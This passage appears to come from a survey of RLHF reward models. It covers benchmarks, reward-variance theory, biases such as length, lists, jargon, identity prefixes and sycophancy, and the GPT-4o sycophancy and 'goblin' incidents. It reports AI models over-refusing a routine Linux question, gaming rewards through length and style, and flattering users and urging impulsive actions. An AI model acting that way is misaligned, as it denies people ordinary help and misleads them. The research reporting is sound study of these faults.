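A deeper problem is that developers train a reward model to predict choices, but their goal is a good policy. Lambert and Calandra called this objective mismatch in 2023, borrowing the term from a branch of reinforcement learning in which a program learns to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions, then plans with those predictions. More accurate predictions don't always give better plans. A delivery robot whose route depends on an icy ramp would do better with a crude map that marks the ice than with a map that leaves it out but is excellent everywhere else.

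RLHF has more places for such a mismatch, which can arise between any two of the reward model, the policy and the evaluation of the finished policy. The reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons that may not resemble what users ask. The policy may raise its score in ways that don't help anyone. The evaluation may cover only some of the uses that matter. Lambert and Calandra object to the common assumption that a model is improving as long as its reward is rising. One of their examples is Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. They suspect that reward models give too much credit to phrases such as safety warnings, which the policy then overuses.

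DPO simplifies the problem by merging the reward model with the policy, but developers still have to choose the right comparisons and evaluate the result. Lambert and Calandra's position paper reports no new experiments, so it doesn't establish how large the mismatch is. Later studies measured it by training policies with different reward models and comparing the results.

### The first benchmarks, and a test against human votes

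RewardBench (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse response, and covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Many pairs come from existing tests of language models, and some contrast working code with buggy code. RM-Bench reused the same pool of prompts but varied the style and length of the responses.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked whether such scores predict what happens after training. Their benchmark, PPE, has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website (now LMArena) where users compare the answers of two unnamed models. The other contains 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, each with 32 responses sampled from one model. They dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses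 were correct, since these would reward lucky guesses or be too easy.

The researchers then used each of nine well-known reward models to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response that a reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and a lower-ranked one became the rejected response. The researchers ran DPO on these pairs and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena for six days, where the policies and a few models without this training received 12,190 votes.

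| Reward model that labelled the pairs | Accuracy on PPE's checkable answers | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
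| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Four of the nine reward models therefore produced no measurable improvement in the policy, although the team had chosen them partly for their high RewardBench scores. Among these nine, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies. The best and worst policies are 44 points apart, so users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time.

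PPE did better, with a correlation of 0.77 between its scores and the human ranking. Plain accuracy on the human votes was the most useful measure. Testing whether a reward model could rank the 20 language models in the right overall order was almost useless, perhaps because it averages away the results on individual pairs. A reward model's results on its weaker kinds of prompt predicted the policy's quality better than its average did, with the correlation for accuracy peaking at 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

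These correlations come from nine reward models, one starting policy and an offline method. With nine points, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the team found it after comparing many measures. The votes in the benchmark and the votes on the trained policies came from the same website, which should make them easier to match. Several members of the PPE team had also helped to build the Athene reward models that came first and second, though voters didn't know which policy they were judging. The evidence that RewardBench is a poor guide to the best reward model is stronger than the evidence that PPE is a good replacement.

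### RewardBench 2: one right answer in four

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. Older benchmarks took their prompts from tests that developers also use to evaluate policies, so the two kinds of score can agree just because the prompts overlap. In five of the six domains, a reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two responses. A reward model that ranked the correct response above each incorrect one 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three comparisons right on only 51% of prompts.

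| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the incorrect responses | Score of the top reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, often subtle ones | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break an exact rule, such as ending every sentence with an emoji | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | They reach the wrong answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that calls for a refusal | 96.7 |
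| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other responses are equally right | 81.2 |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model, scored highest in the 2025 paper, averaging 84.1. It beat much larger language models acting as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5, although Gemini scored much higher in mathematics, at 89.8. The average gives each domain equal weight, so one prompt about precise instructions counts about three times as much as one about focus. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

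The team then compared benchmark scores with performance in two uses of a reward model. For best-of-n sampling, a Tülu 3 model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models scored them. The average quality of the top-scoring responses correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. The researchers used a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger ones got so many right that the choice of reward model made little difference. The correlation may therefore be lower when a strong model writes the responses.

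Benchmark scores predicted performance much less well with PPO. The team trained the same Tülu 3 model with each of 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. Before this training, the model scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, trained on comparisons that cover PPO's prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
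| Built on Tülu 3, trained on deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, trained only on comparisons from elsewhere | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best responses in best-of-16, yet they barely improved the policy. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a difference of almost 19 points on the benchmark made no consistent difference to the result. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO score is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three trained on flipped labels. RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE showed the same pattern, so switching benchmarks would not have avoided the problem.

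Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should share the policy's lineage, meaning that it should start from the same post-trained model or a closely related one. A shared base model wasn't enough, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both built from the same one. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

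The reason is unclear. In a separate test on 977 prompts, the team found that reward models slightly favour responses from the model they started from. A mismatched reward model might therefore push a policy towards responses typical of another model, but nobody has shown that this explains the gap. The rule also has exceptions. Rufus-Air, whose base model belongs to the GLM family, improved under a reward model built on Qwen3. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, a Llama policy improved under the InternLM2 reward model with 7 billion parameters but not under a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1. The lineage finding rests on three mismatched reward models and one policy, so it is a good reason to test for the problem but not to rule out every reward model from another family.

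### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy gradient methods also use the distances between them. Razin and colleagues study a quantity that captures those distances. The reward variance for a prompt is the variance of the scores that the reward model gives to the policy's own responses. It equals half the average squared gap between two of them:

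$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x, y) - r(x, y'))^2\big].$$

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write any of four summaries, which score 6, 3, 2 and 1. The variance of the scores is 3.5. If each score were 100 times closer to the average, the scores would be 3.03, 3.00, 2.99 and 2.98. Accuracy would be the same, because the order hasn't changed, but the variance would fall to 0.00035.

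To see how this slows training, take a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for each response and turns these numbers into probabilities with the usual softmax function. Write $\bar r$ for the average score. Raising the number for response $y$ changes the average score at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$. These rates make up the gradient, and its squared length is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y) - \bar r)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)^2 = \mathrm{Var}[r],$$

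because a probability is never smaller than its own square. The slope can't be steeper than the standard deviation of the scores. In the squeezed example every part of the gradient is a hundred times smaller, so training starts on nearly flat ground.

In a real language model, all responses share the same parameters, but the gradient still vanishes as the variance does. Razin and colleagues prove that the higher derivatives shrink too, which means that the ground can't suddenly become steep a short distance away. Their first theorem gives a minimum training time. The time needed to raise the average of any reward by a fixed amount, whether the proxy or the gold reward, grows at least as fast as

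$$\big(\text{average reward variance under the starting policy}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum by 10.

The other two theorems use the simplified policy. The first shows that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the gold reward rises arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises quickly. The inaccurate one scores a single good response far above everything else and ranks nearly all the rest wrongly. Training then moves straight to the good response, in a time that depends on how likely the policy was to write it at the start. The second theorem shows that no ranking of reward models is right for every policy. Suppose one reward model singles out good response A and another good response B. A policy that often writes A but almost never B learns quickly from the first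 model and hardly at all from the second, while the reverse is true of a policy that often writes B but almost never A.

These results prove that such cases exist, not that accurate reward models generally train policies badly. The detailed version of the second theorem shows that, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy well and others train it badly. For best-of-n sampling, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results much better than PPO results.

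Comparing the variance of different reward models is meaningful only after putting their scores on a common scale, as Razin and colleagues do in their experiments, because multiplying every score by 100 raises the variance 10,000-fold without adding information. On a common scale, the variance shows how much of a reward model's range falls among responses that the policy is likely to write. The theorems also assume exact gradients of the plain objective, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group, which enlarges small gaps between rewards along with any noise in them.

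### An experiment with a flattened reward

To test the theory, the researchers used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They used it to label pairs of responses and trained five proxy reward models on the labels. The proxies differed in how many prompts had pairs written by the starting policy, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose responses were written by other models. The researchers made a sixth reward model by compressing the gold scores without changing their order.

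| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy with RLOO for six passes over the prompts, three times with each reward model. The squeezed reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes, even training on the unaltered gold reward raised it more slowly than training on one of the proxies, because the gold reward separated the policy's responses less. A proxy's advantage doesn't last, because with longer training the gold reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may fall.

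After one pass, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy on both kinds of response was 0.94. These figures come from no more than seven reward functions, at least one of which the researchers built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative sign for accuracy depends on which reward models they included. The advantage of combining the two measures is a more plausible general lesson, since variance determines how fast the score can rise and accuracy determines how much of that rise is real improvement.

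A second experiment with four public reward models supports this. The least accurate, which scored 65.4 on RewardBench, had the highest variance for every policy tested. It produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the gold reward. The reward model that raised the gold reward most differed between policies, as the last theorem predicts.

The table also shows why developers should test a reward model on the policy's own responses. Of the five proxies, the one trained without on-policy pairs had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback but the lowest on the responses it would have to score. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy train policies poorly and tend to cause reward hacking.

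### More accurate judges, worse stories

Reward variance doesn't apply directly to a judge that only picks the better of two responses, but Raychev and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness for such judges in their story-writing experiments. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on the gold evaluator's labels. At every size, those that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold evaluator on held-out pairs more often than those that gave only a verdict.

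The team then trained policies with these judges. The gold evaluator rated the policy trained with the verdict-only judge higher in seven of eight matched settings.

| Policy (parameters) | Judge (parameters) | Lead of the verdict-only judge at the policy's peak (Elo points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
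| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, enough to win about 67% of comparisons. The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the recorded comparisons, not how much the results would change if the team retrained the judges and policies.

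More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 79.2% of held-out pairs after 250 steps of its own training and on 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced a better policy when used for training.

One possible explanation is that accuracy counts a judge's mistakes without regard to what each does to the policy. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between two responses' log-ratios, as in the DPO loss. The loss for a correct verdict is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and for a wrong one it is $-\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Since $\sigma(u) + \sigma(-u) = 1$, the two gradients differ by exactly

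$$\beta\, \nabla_\theta \Delta.$$

This difference varies from pair to pair in size and direction. A judge's mistakes may largely cancel out if they are scattered, but they add up if they all favour the same habit, even at the same error rate. Raychev and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did not measure it.

The paper also gives reasons for caution about its main result. The gold evaluator was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories and matches those votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but nobody has checked it against people's judgements of the stories that the policies wrote. It is also a verdict-only model from the same Qwen3 family as all the judges. On unfamiliar stories, it and the verdict-only judges might both revert to preferences they shared before their training, which would give those judges an unfair advantage. In addition, the verdict-only judges were trained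 by supervised learning and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so reasoning may not explain the difference in their results.

In a small check, another judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, preferred the stories from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to settle which stories were better. In one setting where the verdict-only stories had high gold ratings, 94% of them began with the same line, which few readers would count as good writing. The study is therefore strong evidence that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can fail to predict the gold reward after training, but weak evidence that verdict-only judges lead to better stories.

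### Does a larger reward model train a better policy?

While developing Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared scalar reward models that differed mainly in size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 comparisons. RewardBench scores rose from 92.0 for the smallest to 95.2 for the largest, which means the largest made about 40% fewer errors.

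The team then used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest reward model gave the best results on ArenaHard when the scoring corrected for style. The policy trained with the smallest raised its reward by writing longer responses, and its ArenaHard score depended heavily on the style correction. Response length stayed much more stable with the largest. The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model was also about three points better at competition mathematics, while coding results differed by less than one point.

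Training with the smallest reward model was also unstable. It first collapsed soon after 350 steps, but remained stable for 950 steps after the team changed how it averaged the loss and squashed the rewards into the range from −1 to 1. Training with the largest reward model, on a different policy, was stable without these measures or a KL penalty. Comparing two reward models under identical settings may therefore partly measure which one the settings suit.

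Raychev and colleagues also found that a larger judge helps, even when it exceeds the policy in size. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge with a 14-billion one raised the peak rating by 231 Elo points. Among reasoning judges, however, the 14-billion one did slightly worse than the 8-billion one. These results agree with the simulations in which larger proxies delayed over-optimisation.

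Size is a poor guide to quality when reward models come from different developers. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the 340-billion-parameter reward model came last, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model beat the 20-billion-parameter version. Those reward models differed in training data as well as size, and the policies learned from one fixed batch of pairs, which gave them less opportunity to exploit a weak reward model.

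### What a sound test must include

Benchmarks are useful for rejecting bad reward models. The three reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on flipped labels scored worst on RewardBench 2 and produced poor policies, and the NVIDIA team found that low RewardBench scores usually led to poor results after RLHF. To choose among the reward models that pass, a developer needs measurements on the policy that will learn from them.

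The developer can sample several responses to each training prompt from the policy to be trained and have people, or a reliable checker, compare them. These comparisons can be used to measure the reward model's accuracy on the kind of responses it will score in training. The developer can also use the samples to measure the reward variance of each candidate reward model, once all the candidates' scores are on a common scale. Results for each kind of prompt should stay separate, because a good average can hide a domain where the reward model is close to guessing. The developer should repeat the measurements on responses from later in training, because the policy changes as it learns, and a reward model that separates good and bad responses well at the start can fail once most responses are long and polished.

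Some faults in a reward model appear only when a policy is trained against it, so the last stage is a short training run with each remaining candidate. The developer should choose settings that suit each reward model and evaluate several saved versions of each policy, since the candidates can rank differently at the peak of a run than at the end. Repeating the runs with different random seeds shows how much of the difference between candidates is due to chance. The evaluation must not use the reward model itself or a closely related model, and it should correct for the length and style of responses.

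It also needs enough comparisons. With 80, as in Raychev and colleagues' check, the uncertainty is about 11 percentage points either way. Distinguishing a true win rate of 52.5% from an even split takes about 1,500 comparisons. Frick and colleagues came close to this standard, averaging about 2,000 comparisons per policy, all judged by people, but they trained each policy only once and from a single starting model. Razin and colleagues repeated their runs and varied the policy, but relied on a learned gold reward throughout.

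## What faults have been found in real reward models?

Researchers can find many faults in a reward model without training a policy against it. They change only one feature of a response and check whether the score changes the way people's judgements do. Other faults became known only after a company released a model and its users noticed something odd.

### Length

Longer answers are often more informative, but a reward model can also score an answer higher merely because it is longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three public datasets, including WebGPT, which contains human judgements of long answers to questions. They grouped responses from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the average scores within each group. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average score by 0.82 overall but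 by only 0.02 among responses of similar length.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens $n$ and a target length $L$ of between 120 and 250 tokens:

$$r = 1 - \left|\frac{n}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The table gives win rates against the starting policy, with language models imitating human annotators as judges.

| Dataset | Average tokens before PPO | After PPO | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
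|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The judges may have liked long answers too, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the formula averaged only 118 tokens. When the researchers instead took the longest of eight responses from the starting policy, the responses averaged 141 tokens but had a win rate of only 48%. They suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy added description as it lengthened its answers. A win over the starting policy is therefore poor evidence that a reward model has learned anything beyond length.

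The datasets favoured longer responses only slightly, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

### Lists, jargon and vague claims

A correlation can't separate the effect of length from the effects of features that come with it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time. Because rewriting also introduces other changes, the model then rewrote each altered response to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs.

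Four open reward models trained on the same public dataset, Skywork, disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of response pairs. On the pairs testing jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. When one response used a list, the models chose it in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked the lists about as much, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs.

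The reward models chose sycophantic replies only slightly less often than people did, but often in different cases, disagreeing with people on about 40% of the individual pairs. Three commercial language models used as judges did worse, choosing the sycophantic reply roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The training data is part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, annotators had chosen the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The model had learned to reward features that people mildly disliked when they saw them in isolation. Each feature had 100 pairs with three votes on each, so some of the measured disagreement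 must be noise in the human majority, but noise alone wouldn't produce opposite signs.

### Three or four words that change the ranking

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model's choice depends on who appears to be speaking. They added a statement such as "I am a woman." to the start of a response and left everything else unchanged. Their main example was a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on upvotes from a Reddit forum for legal advice.

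This model preferred a response beginning with "I am a woman." to the same response without that sentence in 98.8% of cases, and to the same response beginning with "I am a man." in 90.5%. It preferred a response beginning with "I am black." to the same response without it 99.4% of the time. The model normally picked the better of two answers 79% of the time, but its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when only the worse answer began with "I am a woman."

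The direction of the bias depended on the data. On Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, whose responses came from language models, the reward models preferred responses with no prefix, and usually ranked "I am white." above "I am black." The underlying language models favoured different prefixes before training but mostly agreed after training on the same Reddit data, so Kumar and colleagues attribute the bias to the data. Few real responses start this way, and these reward models read both responses together instead of scoring each alone. The experiment shows that a short prefix can change a ranking, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in use.

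### Does preference data reward flattery?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

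To see whether human feedback encourages this, the team had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. They then predicted the human choice with

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if response $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ does and 0 if neither does, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

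Sharma and colleagues then used the preference model behind Claude 2 to select responses and to train a model. Stronger optimisation increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. They also tried placing a request for truthful answers before each conversation the preference model scored, and best-of-n sampling with this version gave more truthful responses. The same network could evidently detect truthful responses, but its ordinary scores gave truthfulness too little weight.

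A count of agreeable responses includes both sycophantic responses and those that agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. This grader matched human labels on about 92% of test items. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, and how the gap varies with the kind of claim.

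| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims (points) | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

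People's preference for agreement is modest overall and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. A troubling exception is Chatbot Arena, whose voters favoured agreement most when users were wrong about moral or personal matters. Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, shows almost no such preference. Who judges the responses and what developers ask them to do therefore affect how much the data reward flattery.

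A weak KL penalty can magnify even a modest preference. Excluding ties, HH-RLHF's annotators chose the more agreeable response with odds of about 1.4 to 1. If a reward model learned only that preference, the odds would rise to about 35 to 1 under the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$, though real reward models also learn preferences that can favour disagreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies often left unclear whether the increase in sycophancy after RLHF came from the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or their interaction.

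Language-model judges used in place of human labellers can also reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that would make such a judge favour sycophantic replies, then wrote rubrics around them, including empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on rubrics that played them down. Rubrics built around randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

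### Values that no annotator taught

A reward model accurately summarises people's comparisons only if all its preferences come from them. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested this by scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2, Google's open model.

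One developer had built two of the ten reward models from different language models. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "love", and the Llama version to forms of "freedom". The Llama version ranked "homosexuals" second to last, just above a fragment of program code. The researchers suspect that terms for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that annotators reject, so reward models learn to penalise the words themselves.

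They also compared the scores with 1.8 million votes on a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. "Black people" came around 200th of some 7,500 items in the human ranking and around 6,600th in the reward models' average ranking. The voters are not a representative sample, and the site's question differs from the one the reward models answered, but the gap between the rankings is too large to dismiss easily. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Human preferences for helpful answers wouldn't explain this, but language models do learn word frequency in pretraining.

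In the later study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the split between love and freedom. They used word lists from psychology for two groups of values: agency, such as success and ability, and communion, such as family and friendship. They put 27 versions of the question to ten reward models. The models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Gemma did. On average, the Gemma models' ten top tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, in another 27 prompts, the Llama models instead ranked communion words higher and the Gemma models ranked agency words higher.

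The language models had the same leanings before anyone turned them into reward models. To measure them, the researchers used the relation behind DPO, in which the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as a reward. Rare tokens can have huge ratios that never affect what either model writes, so the researchers weighted each ratio by the token's average probability:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

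where $p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities. A token that goes from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of only 0.0000035. One that goes from 0.1 to 0.4 has a log-ratio of 1.39 and a weighted score of 0.35. Going from a small Gemma model to a small Llama one, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 shared tokens and "Love" the second lowest. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models that the team compared.

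The team then trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical settings and the same 77,000 comparisons. The difference in values between them narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the difference, and even then reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two.

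This happens because training changes the network only as far as the recorded choices require. Few comparisons bear on whether freedom matters more than love, so pretraining still largely determines how the reward model ranks such answers. Two developers who start from different pretrained models can therefore use the same labels and training method and get reward models with different values, even though no annotator expressed those values.

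Kumar and colleagues' reward models converged on the same biases whatever language model they started from, which seems to conflict with Christian and colleagues' findings. The two results are compatible if Reddit's upvotes carried a strong signal related to the prefixes, while the comparisons in Christian and colleagues' experiment contained little information about love or freedom. In that case, preference data would override the effects of pretraining where the data are informative and leave them in place elsewhere. Christian and colleagues did not train a policy in either of their studies, so how far these one-word preferences affect full answers remains untested.

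### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

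OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

As with the weight on cost in Safe RLHF, changing the weights on the signals can put a flattering reply ahead of an honest one, even if each signal scores both replies as before. OpenAI did not publish its weights or any measure of how much more sycophantic the model became.

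Thumbs data also differ from comparisons because a user rates a single reply without seeing an alternative. The rating records whether that reply was pleasing, not whether a franker one would have been more useful. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes a comment by Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on the 2020 summarisation study, calling the use of any thumbs-up data risky.

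OpenAI's pre-release tests had the same fault. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but their approval was the same kind of evidence that had gone into the reward. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because the users liked it, a decision it later called wrong. It has since said that behaviour or personality problems can block a release even when the measured results are good.

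### A reward for goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The mentions increased again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces them to a reward for Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality meant to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in other responses.

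To find the cause, researchers compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score responses with either word higher. This figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, or how many responses mentioned goblins.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The model uses the same parameters for all responses, so reinforcing a habit in one setting can strengthen it in others. Reused training data may have spread the habit further, because OpenAI trains new models partly on text from earlier ones. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

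OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in its coding tool, Codex. The company doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a network trained on comparisons or from a language model with written criteria. It also reports no training run that differed only in this reward, so the evidence for the cause is strong but indirect.

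### Repairing the data

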